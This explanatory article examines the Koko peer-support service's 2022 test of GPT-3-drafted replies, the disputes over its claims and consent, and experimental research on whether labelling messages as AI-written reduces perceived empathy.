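# The Koko GPT-3 test and research on whether disclosing AI authorship reduces perceived empathy

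## What did Koko do with GPT-3, and what did its founder report?

Koko is a nonprofit mental-health service that runs online peer support, in which ordinary people rather than clinicians give one another emotional help. For a few days in October 2022, it let volunteers answer distressed strangers with replies drafted by GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, reported on Twitter that recipients had rated the replies highly, and then wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine".

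Journalists and researchers have since repeated that sentence as evidence about perceived empathy, meaning how far a reader judges that a message shows understanding, shared feeling and care, whatever its author felt. Morris's own account of the test doesn't support the usual claim that Koko found AI-written comfort works until the reader learns where it came from, but it doesn't support the opposite claim either.

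### How a message travelled

Koko has run its service since 2015. By early 2023 it said it had more than 2 million users, most of them adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023). People reach it through messaging apps such as Discord and Telegram, and a chatbot called Kokobot manages the whole exchange.

Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) describes how its reporters tried Koko on Discord. The bot asked them to pick a topic, such as dating, school or eating disorders, describe the problem and tag their "most negative thought" about it. It then sent the post to another user. While they waited, it asked them to help someone else, so the helpers on Koko were often people who had come for help themselves. The bot offered a few stock openers, such as "I've been there", for them to complete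 in their own words.

The October test gave these helpers a much fuller suggestion. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a volunteer could write a reply alone or choose to write it "With Koko". If the volunteer chose the second option, GPT-3 drafted a complete reply. Morris told Graber-Stiehl (2023), who reported on the test for *Nature*, that a disclaimer came before each draft: "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond." The volunteer could send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. If the volunteer sent it, the recipient saw a note that the message was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Recipients never chatted with GPT-3 directly. Such replies are AI-assisted messages, meaning that a person sends them after AI has drafted or edited some or all of the text.

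### The reported results

Morris published the results on 6 January 2023 in a thread, a copy of which is on Upcarta. He wrote that Koko had supported about 4,000 people, using GPT-3 on about 30,000 messages. He reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages "significantly higher than those written by humans on their own (p < .001)", and that response times fell by 50%, "to well under a minute".

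If the drafts had made no difference to ratings, p < .001 means that a gap at least as large as the one Koko saw would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. That is decent evidence that a gap existed, but it doesn't show how large the gap was, because even a trivial difference can pass this test with thousands of ratings. In the thread, Morris didn't give the average ratings, the rating scale or the number of recipients who rated messages.

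Sources even disagree on what the figure of 30,000 counts. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* gives it as the number of AI-assisted messages that volunteers sent, but *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* gives it as the number of posts for which Koko offered a draft. Volunteers accepted the offer about half the time, which would mean they sent about 15,000 AI-assisted messages. Outsiders can't check which count is right, because Morris told NBC News that he had no official data to share, and he did not plan to publish the results, according to Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment [Updated]*, a report for the technology site Ars Technica.

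### Who were the "people" who learned?

Despite the good ratings, Morris wrote, Koko "pulled this from our platform pretty quickly". He explained that people had learned of the machine's part in the messages, and added, "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty." He attributed this to a machine's lack of lived experience and effort. Most readers took "people" to mean the recipients. On that reading, Koko had hidden the AI from thousands of people in distress, then told them, and their appreciation had collapsed. The thread drew an immediate outcry.

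Morris posted clarifications on Twitter the next day, which Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) reproduces. He wrote, "We were not pairing people up to chat with GPT-3, without their knowledge." He said the feature was opt-in and that "Everyone knew about the feature when it was live for a few days." This made his original sentence harder to understand, because it implied that some people learned about the AI only later. *Controversial Experiment Saw Mental Health Support Provided Using AI* (Felton, 2023) reported that critics had noticed the conflict within days.

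Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team, but according to NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health* (2023), he meant the peer supporters, the volunteers who sent the replies. Neither outlet quotes him directly on this point.

The first answer looks more likely. NowThis drew on the follow-up tweets, but the ones it quotes are about who knew of the feature, not who found the replies hollow. Morris's statements elsewhere fit Gizmodo's version much better. He told Vice that over time you pick up on the flavour of the messages "(at least to me)" and start to see which ones the helper had barely edited, and that this "changes the dynamic in my opinion". He told Gizmodo that messages "felt better in some way when I could sense they were more human-written". A statement he signed a few days after the thread described it as Morris sharing "my belief" that GPT-3 alone lacks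 something people need (Koko, 2023). These are impressions rather than measurements, from someone who ran the service, knew about the test and had read a lot of the output.

Morris's impression was also about style rather than disclosure, since he was describing how a practised reader comes to recognise formulaic text. An ordinary recipient had far less practice. By Koko's figures, recipients got an average of about four to eight AI-assisted messages each, depending on what the 30,000 figure refers to. It is unknown whether they noticed a pattern.

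### How the remark became a finding

Later accounts mostly dropped these qualifications. *Mental health startup criticized for AI use*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, replaced Morris's "people" with "users". *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* went further, saying that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned of the AI, but Morris's thread reported no comparison of ratings before and after disclosure. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* said Koko's leaders "found" that users could often spot the bot's replies and disliked them once they knew. The magazine spoke to Morris, so he may have told it more than he had told others, but it says he described the experiment on Twitter. It also mentions the notice on the messages, but not that the notice makes the finding puzzling.

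The retelling reached the research literature, where Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* that Koko's users felt misled when they realised AI was involved. The episode also helped start a line of research. The psychologist Anat Perry became interested in human responses to AI after coming across Koko, according to *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), a lecture report in the newspaper The Justice. In the lecture, Perry described an "artificial-empathy paradox": fluent, empathic replies lose their effect once the reader realises that a machine wrote them. Perry's laboratory has since run its own experiments, so evidence for the idea no longer depends on Koko.

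Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues handled the episode more carefully. Their paper *In praise of empathic AI* cites the Gizmodo report only when raising the question of whether people would reject expressions of empathy that they knew came from an AI, which the researchers called open. That seems to reflect what Koko had published, which raised a question worth testing but did not test it.

### Actual source and stated source

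Koko stated that whenever a volunteer used a GPT-3 draft, the recipient saw a notice that Koko Bot had helped. If that is accurate, the messages rated above human-written ones already carried that notice when recipients rated them. The ratings are therefore not evidence that disclosure removed the value of the replies.

The results Koko's founder reported don't show that disclosure did no harm. Understanding why requires distinguishing a message's actual source (who or what wrote it) from its stated source (who or what the reader is told wrote it). A label effect is the change in ratings caused by the stated source alone when the words or their actual source are held constant.

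At Koko the two sources changed together. Messages that volunteers wrote alone had no notice, and messages with GPT-3 drafts had one. The gap in ratings that Morris reported is therefore a sum of several things:

observed gap = effect of GPT-3's words + label effect + effect of which volunteers used drafts, and for which posts

Morris reported only that the total was positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-3's wording raised ratings by 0.5 points, the notice lowered them by 0.3, and the third term was zero. AI-assisted messages would still have rated 0.2 points higher, and Koko could not have known that the notice had cancelled more than half of the benefit. The total could also have been the same if the notice had made no difference or had raised ratings.

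The third term is a problem because volunteers decided when to use the drafts. They may have used them for the posts they found hardest, which would lower the ratings of AI-assisted messages, or for simple posts where almost any sympathetic reply would have been enough, which would raise them. More conscientious volunteers may also have used the feature more or less often than others. Without random assignment, there is no way to tell whether the error raises or lowers the ratings.

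The notice may also have been unclear. "Koko Bot" was the name of the program that greeted users, collected their posts and had long supplied canned openers, so a recipient could easily have thought "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" referred to that program, without realizing that a language model had composed the sentences. Morris said that recipients "could decide to read or not" the line. The notice could hardly affect people who didn't take it in, and nobody knows how many recipients believed that AI had written what they were reading.

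A proper test of disclosure would randomly show some recipients a clear notice and others none, on identical messages, and then check what each group believed about who wrote them. To measure the effect of the words as well, researchers have to show people both human and AI texts under both human and AI labels. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used this design in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. Each participant read advice from both people and GPT-4, under a label assigned at random regardless of the real author. They also excluded participants who could not recall what they had been told about authorship. Koko had reported a randomised label test of its own in 2018, in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, but its October 2022 trial had no such design.

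### The dispute over consent

Most of Morris's critics objected mainly that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without informed consent (agreement given after learning what a study involves and its risks) or review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that vets research on people before it begins. They were less concerned with the quality of the evidence.

The volunteers have the weaker complaint, since they chose to use the feature and saw the robot disclaimer. But Graber-Stiehl reported that they did not know at the time that GPT-3 was writing the drafts. "Everyone knew about the feature" may be true in the sense that volunteers knew some bot was making suggestions. It is less convincing if it means they understood what kind of system they were using, since the same bot had previously offered them phrases like "I've been there".

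Recipients had much less say, since they could not choose to receive only human-written replies and could avoid an AI-assisted message only by not reading it. Koko's introduction on Discord had promised them "real people who truly get you". Morris answered that nobody could use the service without giving consent. His critics did not think that a general agreement was enough. The psychologist John Grohol argued in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023) that consent has to be informed, that the notice was cryptic, and that no objective researcher could verify the claim that everyone knew. He also pointed out that Morris had not said how many drafts the volunteers had substantially edited, which matters if human supervision is supposed to be the safeguard.

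On the missing review, Morris said that a university study of this kind would have been "exempt" because the test added no risk, involved no deception and collected no names, phone numbers or other identifying details. He added that similar earlier Koko research had been exempt. He also told the news site Insider that the test was not a university study but "just a product feature explored", although the thread had called it an experiment and quoted a p-value.

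Some critics seem to have overreached in accusing Koko of breaking the law. Ars Technica and Gizmodo both corrected articles that had overstated the legal requirement for consent. Edwards explained in the correction that the federal rule at issue covers only federal research. Alex John London, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's Center for Ethics and Policy, told NBC News that people are often shocked to learn that no US laws specifically govern research with humans (quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Alex John London*). A private company offering support outside formal medicine had very wide freedom to do what Koko did.

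Morris's clarifications answer some of the ethical objections better than others. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called it "grossly unethical" to use the technology without informing users. But he also described the facts as murky in *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*, and his verdict applied only if clients had not known or consented. If the notice appeared on every message, his criticism is weaker, although a vague notice is not the full disclosure he wanted.

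Other objections don't depend on secrecy. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose", because people who seek support are in a vulnerable state. He added that Koko's helpers lacked the training that makes peer support effective, and that AI that hadn't been tested for health care could give inappropriate advice. The linguist Emily Bender asked Vice who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was pushing that responsibility onto the volunteers who chose to use the drafts. *Shaping the Emerging Norms of Using Large Language Models in Social Computing* (2023) concluded that Morris's clarification had not resolved all the concerns.

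Morris said he should have worded the first tweet better and shouldn't have tried to discuss the subject on Twitter, though he had done so to be transparent. He told Gizmodo that whether work like this outside universities should go through IRBs was "an important question" for the whole industry. The feature was already gone by then. Koko promised that its clinical advisory board would meet to discuss guidelines for future work, "specifically regarding IRB approval". Grohol was unimpressed that this meeting would come months after the test, and recalled that Koko had also angered people in 2017 by releasing its bot on two Reddit forums without warning.

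## Do the same words seem less empathic when people are told that AI wrote them?

Koko had tested this question nearly five years before it tried GPT-3. In January 2018, it randomly gave 1,284 new users one of two introductions to the first reply they received. One credited the reply to another user and the other to the robot, though other users had written every reply. Morris and three colleagues reported in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* that 510 of 842 users (60.6%) rated the reply "good" when they thought another user had written it, compared with 227 of 440 (51.6%) when they thought the robot had.

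With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 15 percentage points. The best estimate is 9 points, so the robot introduction led to about one fewer "good" rating for every eleven users. Researchers usually express gaps like this as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average). Koko's gap converts to a d of about 0.2, which is small by convention, while 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

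Unlike most later experiments, this one studied people seeking help with their own problems from a support service. But it didn't isolate the label's effect very cleanly. The robot introduced its reply with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought", while the peer introduction had no apology. Morris and his colleagues hoped this modesty would make users more forgiving, but conceded that it might have made them more critical. The robot also offered its thought "while you wait for responses", which implied that a person's reply was still on the way. And some peers presumably wrote about their own lives, which would sound odd coming from a machine.

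All of this could have exaggerated how much the label lowered ratings. But the researchers couldn't check whether users believed the robot story, and disbelief would have shrunk the gap. The measure was also crude, because users chose only between "good", "ok" and "bad". Those ratings measured general approval, and perceived empathy was probably only part of that.

In the same paper, Morris and his colleagues suggested that machine empathy might always seem inauthentic because a machine has no lived experience and makes no effort. Morris gave almost the same explanation in January 2023, so he may have based it as much on the 2018 result as on the GPT-3 test.

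### Separating the words from the label

Koko's experiment used only human-written replies, so it couldn't show whether an AI might write well enough to make up for the label. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) addressed this with a two-by-two design that separately varied who wrote a message and who was said to have written it.

The researchers asked people recruited online to record a description of a complex situation they were facing. Each person later received one reply, written either by another participant or by Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. They kept the two kinds of reply to a similar length. They then told each recipient that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, regardless of who wrote it, which produced four groups.

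In all, 456 people finished the study. The main outcome was feeling heard, which meant feeling understood, validated and valued. Recipients rated six statements about this from 1 to 7, including statements that the reply made them feel understood, accepted and cared for.

*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language class page on statistics, reanalyses the data. The first two columns of numbers below show its estimates, in points on the seven-point scales. The last column is their sum.

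| Rating | Effect of AI's words | Effect of the AI label | AI reply against human reply, both labelled truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| "The responder understood me" | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Adding the columns is reasonable because the AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount whoever had actually written the reply. For feeling heard, the drop was d = 0.52 for AI replies and d = 0.51 for human ones. The AI label therefore almost cancelled out the benefit of AI's better wording. When both sources were labelled truthfully, the difference between them was d = −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

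*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes the truthfully labelled replies as equivalent, which is slightly too strong because the 95% confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.20) allows a modest advantage for either side. Still, the result counts against the idea that AI comfort becomes worthless when people know its source, since replies with an AI label averaged 5.1 out of 7 for feeling heard.

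The label also lowered ratings of connection about three times as much as ratings of accuracy. People who thought Bing Chat had written the reply were fairly willing to agree that it summarised their situation correctly, but they felt much less connected to its author.

The human writers in this comparison were strangers from an online research panel. Yin and colleagues found that the AI offered more emotional support, while the human writers tended to give more practical suggestions, which may do less to make someone feel heard. A close friend or a trained counsellor might have been much harder for the AI to match.

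### When AI writes every reply

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) used AI for every reply and changed only whether people were told that a human or an AI had written it. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations from their own lives, and those who believed a person had answered rated the reply as more empathic and supportive. The result held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, people also felt more comforted and validated, and less disturbed or annoyed, under the human label. That headline overstates the result, because participants found the replies empathic under either label.

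In Study 1a, 725 participants were told they had been paired with either an AI or another person. They described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and then read a reply from GPT-4. Those who were told they had been paired with a person rated the reply as more empathic (d = 0.34).

To see what that means, imagine picking one person at random from each group. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the person in the human-label group gave the higher rating is

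Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.34 / 1.41) = Φ(0.24) ≈ 0.60

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula includes √2 because the difference between two people's ratings varies more than a single person's rating. If the label made no difference, the answer would be 50%. So the label matters, but in about four pairs out of ten the person who was told "AI" would give the higher rating. This is an approximation, because real ratings bunch near the top of the scale and often tie.

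A student replication found a similar effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 and analysed data from 272 people. The label effect was a d of 0.47, which means a randomly chosen rating under the human label would be higher than one under the AI label about 63% of the time. The larger effect probably doesn't mean much, because a sample this small is compatible with a d anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. After Zhao removed outlying ratings, replies averaged 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label, so people seem to have liked the AI-labelled replies too, but less.

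#### Understanding, sharing and caring

Psychologists often divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring about the person and wanting to help. Rubin and colleagues prompted AI to write replies that stressed one part at a time. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies that stressed understanding earned almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI. Replies that stressed shared feeling or care were rated higher when people thought a human had written them.

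Zhao's results were similar, although that experiment used one kind of reply and asked people to rate the three parts of empathy separately. The label significantly reduced ratings of affective and motivational empathy, while the drop for cognitive empathy was smaller and could have been chance (p = .078). This also fits Yin and colleagues' findings on accuracy and connection. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but much less willing to believe that it feels anything or cares.

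#### Suspecting that AI helped

Rubin and colleagues also told some participants that a human wrote the reply, then asked how much they thought AI had helped with it. Those who suspected more AI help rated the reply as less empathic and supportive. This is relevant to Koko, whose volunteers sent AI-assisted messages with only a vague notice.

However, the researchers didn't randomly assign suspicion, so some readers may have suspected AI because they already found a reply flat. Zhao didn't find a significant effect of suspicion. More suspicious readers in the human-label group did give somewhat lower ratings, which is in the same direction, but the sample was too small to show whether suspicion had an effect. Zhao wondered whether people have become more relaxed about others using AI to write. That's possible, but the small sample is enough to explain the lack of a significant result.

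Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, offer better evidence because they randomly assigned whether people were told that AI was involved. In their first study, 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced perceived empathy (d = 0.27), and the joint label reduced it by almost as much (d = 0.26). Readers found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels, so the AI labels didn't lower every rating.

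The joint label is the closest match to Koko's "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If the result also holds for peer support, a notice that recipients properly understood would have lowered the ratings of Koko's messages by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Yin and colleagues estimated a larger benefit from AI's wording, around 0.4 standard deviations. So it's quite plausible that Koko's messages rated better overall even if the label did lower their ratings, although neither number comes from Koko's users.

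#### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, and many chose to wait. Some waited even when the human would only read what they wrote and not reply. In *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier preprint reporting five studies, some participants said they would wait up to two years, though they were presumably expressing a principle rather than a plan. Their answer still suggests that ratings don't measure everything people want, because someone can rate an AI reply 8 out of 10 and also want a human to have read their story.

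### Evidence for a smaller penalty

Festor and colleagues found much less evidence that the label matters. Their participants read advice for someone facing a possible breakup, then answered one question about its overall quality and one about each of the three parts of empathy. In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 641 people, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the four ratings. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, whatever the label.

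They described this as a challenge to earlier work, but finding "no significant effect" at their strict threshold of p < .01 doesn't rule out a small one. A small penalty for the AI label fits their results at least as well as no penalty. Average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons (four ratings for each of two actual sources), by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. These aren't eight separate confirmations, because the ratings came from the same readers.

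The second experiment made the label harder to miss by repeating it on every page with an icon of a person or a robot. Among the 500 people analyzed, the AI label now significantly lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy, the paper's term for affective empathy (d = 0.21). Its effects on the other two ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

In the first experiment, 288 of 931 people couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about authorship, even after three reminders. In the second, 103 of 616 couldn't. The researchers excluded these people, which makes sense when measuring the effect of what people believe about authorship. But a real service can't exclude users who overlook its notice, so a small disclosure line probably has a weaker average effect than the experiments measured.

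Festor and colleagues also chose the GPT-4 and human texts that earlier readers had judged most human-sounding. That may have weakened the label's effect, since readers have less reason to think of a machine when the advice sounds human. The participants also weren't looking for comfort themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that people in acute need might react differently.

### The human comparison matters too

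Medical questions produced a much larger advantage for AI's words. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 questions that patients had posted on Reddit, with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT for each. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient and rate a single answer, under either a physician label or a chatbot label. The average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

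| Actual source | Labelled as physician | Labelled as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labeling an answer as the chatbot's lowered its rating by 0.35 points if ChatGPT had written it and by 0.25 if a physician had. Under the same label, ChatGPT's answers scored about a full point higher than the physicians'. With truthful labels, ChatGPT therefore still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58, whereas Yin and colleagues had found roughly a tie. The chatbot label lowered ratings in both studies, but the human answers were weaker in this one. These physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and coders who didn't know who had written the answers judged theirs far more hurried than ChatGPT's.

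Ruben and colleagues classed the label effect as large, but their figure isn't comparable with the values of d above. They appear to have used each question, rather than each participant, as the unit of analysis. Averaging over several raters removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so the same gap looks larger relative to the remaining variation.

The analysis also included only 476 people who had seen the chatbot label, compared with 978 who had seen the physician label. Participants had to identify the stated author correctly to be included, so many who were told "chatbot" probably failed that check. If so, the results describe people who noticed and remembered the label, who may not be typical.

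Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, describes a small study by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain in which 84 clinical psychology students rated excerpts from three human therapy sessions and three AI-generated ones. Without labels, the students rated the AI excerpts higher. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred the excerpts they thought were human, and when the researchers revealed the real sources, the students rated the human excerpts higher. But the phases came in a fixed order, so the students had already rated the material under false labels before they learned the real sources. Their final ratings may partly reflect annoyance at being misled, or a wish to side with their own profession.

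### How large is the label effect?

Most of these estimates fall between d = 0.2 and d = 0.5. The larger ones come from Yin and colleagues (0.49), Zhao (0.47) and Rubin and colleagues' Study 1a (0.34), where people read a reply to something they had just disclosed or recently described. Festor and colleagues and Reis and colleagues used prepared advice and found effects of about 0.2 to 0.3. People may care more about the source when the trouble is their own, but the studies also differ in their questions, labels and AI systems. Users in Koko's 2018 experiment had also brought their own problems, yet the effect was only about 0.2, perhaps because a three-point scale is too coarse to measure small disappointments.

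*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review that Ong and colleagues published in July 2026, also concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate text as less empathic when they believe it came from AI. A companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pools recent papers and preprints on both effects. The review isn't wholly independent of the experiments above, since Ong also co-authored Rubin and colleagues' paper. But other teams have found the label penalty too, Koko with human-written replies and Yin and colleagues with both human and AI ones.

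## Why does the label matter, and does labelled AI support still comfort people?

Morris thought machine comfort feels empty because machines have no lived experience and make no effort. To illustrate the point about effort, he compared an e-card with a physical card from a friend. The words may be the same, but people value the trouble the friend took to choose and post the physical card. Anat Perry has since proposed another reason, which is that people use empathy to judge how much they matter to whoever offers it.

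These explanations all concern what readers believe about the author, so any of them could produce a label effect. Formulaic wording differs because it is in the text regardless of the label.

### A formula that people like

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) breaks supportive replies into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing the problem, validating the person's feelings, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. The first study marked where each tactic appeared in 290 replies by people with a psychology background and 303 by three language models, all answering Reddit posts seeking support.

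At least 97% of each model's replies paraphrased the post, and around 90% or more validated feelings and gave advice. These elements usually came in a similar order. An AI reply might open with "I'm so sorry", alternate between restating the problem and reassuring the person that their feelings make sense, then give advice and information. Depending on the model, 88% to 92% of AI replies followed this pattern, compared with 61% of human replies. A longer version of the pattern covered most of the text in the replies it matched.

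Raters liked the AI replies more, by about d = 0.4, even though the wording was formulaic. Formulaic wording therefore doesn't explain why an AI label lowers ratings, and it is probably part of why unlabelled AI replies are rated so highly.

The formula could still become tiresome. Someone who reads one reply can't tell that thousands of other people got the same structure, but a practised reader like Morris might. Ratings of individual replies don't measure whether the appeal wears off after someone has read twenty of them. Koko's drafts also came from GPT-3, which is older than the models in this study, so its formula may have been different.

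### Lived experience

None of the AI replies in that first study claimed a personal experience, while 17% of the human replies did. In a second study, where the human replies were popular Reddit comments, 68% of them did. AI replies still do well when readers don't know who wrote what, which suggests that lived experience isn't the main thing readers want to see in a reply.

Readers' beliefs about what the author can feel seem to matter more, since Rubin and colleagues found the label penalty mainly in replies that stressed shared feeling or care. This is good evidence for a broad version of Morris's explanation, but it doesn't show that the author must have lived through the same trouble. A friend who has never been divorced can still care about someone who is going through a divorce.

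A chatbot can still comfort some people who know it feels nothing. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for managing stress, one user called "mimicking empathy" annoying. Another could tell they were talking to a bot but felt it was "trying to be understanding".

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude to whoever offers it. A parent's empathy, for example, is valuable even if the child doesn't recognise it as genuine. That may be right about value, but it doesn't explain why the AI label lowers ratings. The paper also argues that attitudes to AI can change, which matters more here because the label penalty might shrink as they do.

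Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Beyond the Assigned Label*. They randomly varied whether 187 people were told that their partner in a single mental health chat was an AI. The label made no statistically significant difference, but people who were more accepting of AI beforehand perceived more empathy and felt the session had done more for them.

I wouldn't conclude from this that attitudes matter and labels don't.

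This is weak evidence against a label effect, though. If the participants were split evenly, a study of this size would miss a true effect of d = 0.3 nearly half the time. The researchers also didn't check whether people believed the label. Acceptance of AI wasn't randomly assigned, so people who accept it may differ in other ways that affect their ratings.

### Effort, and what people choose

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found that people said AI replies took a lot of effort. This is evidence against the idea that AI comfort seems hollow because giving it takes no effort.

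They labelled every reply truthfully. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each one, participants chose a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply from that source. In the first two studies, ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies and undergraduate research assistants wrote the human ones. The third study used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality or collected from crisis responders.

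In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate empathy and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They knew they would later receive real replies to two of them.

| Study | People | Chose human | AI's lead in quality or empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
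| 2: imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3: selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4: own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The preference for humans was consistent but modest, at about 11 or 12 choices out of every 20 in the first two studies. People varied a lot in Study 4, where 48% chose a human for most of their situations, 26% mostly chose AI and 26% split their choices evenly. AI's lead in ratings was much smaller against the selected human replies, so some of its earlier lead came from being compared with weaker ones. In Study 4, people also felt more heard by the AI replies than by the human ones, by 0.26 points.

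The effort ratings count against the simplest form of Morris's explanation, that AI replies seem less empathic because they seem effortless. But perceived effort did matter. In Study 2, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with about 1.0 extra point of empathy for human replies and 0.6 for AI replies. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, also reports experiments where perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

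A narrower form of the explanation is still possible. A long, attentive paragraph can look like hard work even if a machine produced it in seconds, whereas posting a card takes some of a friend's time. Wenger and colleagues asked how much effort the responder had put in, which doesn't separate the appearance of hard work from time actually given up. They suggest that participants may have answered as though the AI were a person, or may not have considered that empathy takes an AI no effort.

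A bigger limitation of the ratings is that people rated only the sources they had chosen. Anyone who picked the AI deck was willing to hear from an AI at that moment, and the people who disliked AI most contributed few ratings of it. The comparison in Study 4 included 119 people who had received one AI reply and one human reply, about two different situations. They may have taken their easier problems to the AI and the painful ones to a human, in which case the AI could have scored higher without writing better replies.

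Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning replies at random, and found that truthfully labelled human and AI replies did about equally well. It's therefore fairly likely that people who accept labelled AI support often find it comforting, but less certain that it would comfort most people more than a human reply would.

### What empathy says about a relationship

Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) could explain why people choose humans for empathy yet rate AI's words highly. On this account, genuine empathy from a person changes what the recipient expects of the relationship, including how close it is and whether the person will be there in future. Empathy that takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced is weaker evidence about the relationship, however well it is worded.

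Desmond Ong makes a similar point in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science (APS). He says that empathy builds a relationship so that people can turn to each other for help later. For this reason, a person might reasonably prefer a friend's clumsy message to a chatbot's message that they agree is better written.

Most of these experiments used strangers, such as research panel members who write one paragraph and have no further contact with the recipient. They offer no future commitment, so on a strict reading of Perry's account the label should hardly matter. Yet it did matter in several of the experiments, including Koko's 2018 test with anonymous peers. Perhaps people carry over habits from ordinary relationships, or any human attention reassures them that they matter to others. A better test would compare messages from friends and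 strangers, with and without AI. If Perry is right, the penalty for using AI should be much larger for friends.

### Labelled AI against trained helpers

Onlookers have no relationship at stake, so they can better judge the words alone. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Dariya Ovsyannikova and two colleagues asked 556 people across four experiments to compare human and AI replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. The human replies came either from five people the researchers chose from a group of ten for their compassionate writing, or from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

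Without labels, participants judged the AI reply better 68% of the time against the selected writers and 74% of the time against the crisis responders. With truthful labels, those figures fell to 57% and 62%. The labels cut AI's margin above 50% by at least half, but participants still preferred its replies in most comparisons.

In the fourth experiment, people even rated the labelled AI replies as more caring, by 3.24 to 2.69 on a five-point scale. The questions were about what a reply expressed, such as concern or an offer of support, and an onlooker can see that in a text without believing that its author cares. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that readers doubt a machine's care.

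The crisis responders were also at a disadvantage because they were trained for telephone calls. A caller can hear a warm voice and answer a question, but someone reading a single paragraph can't do either.

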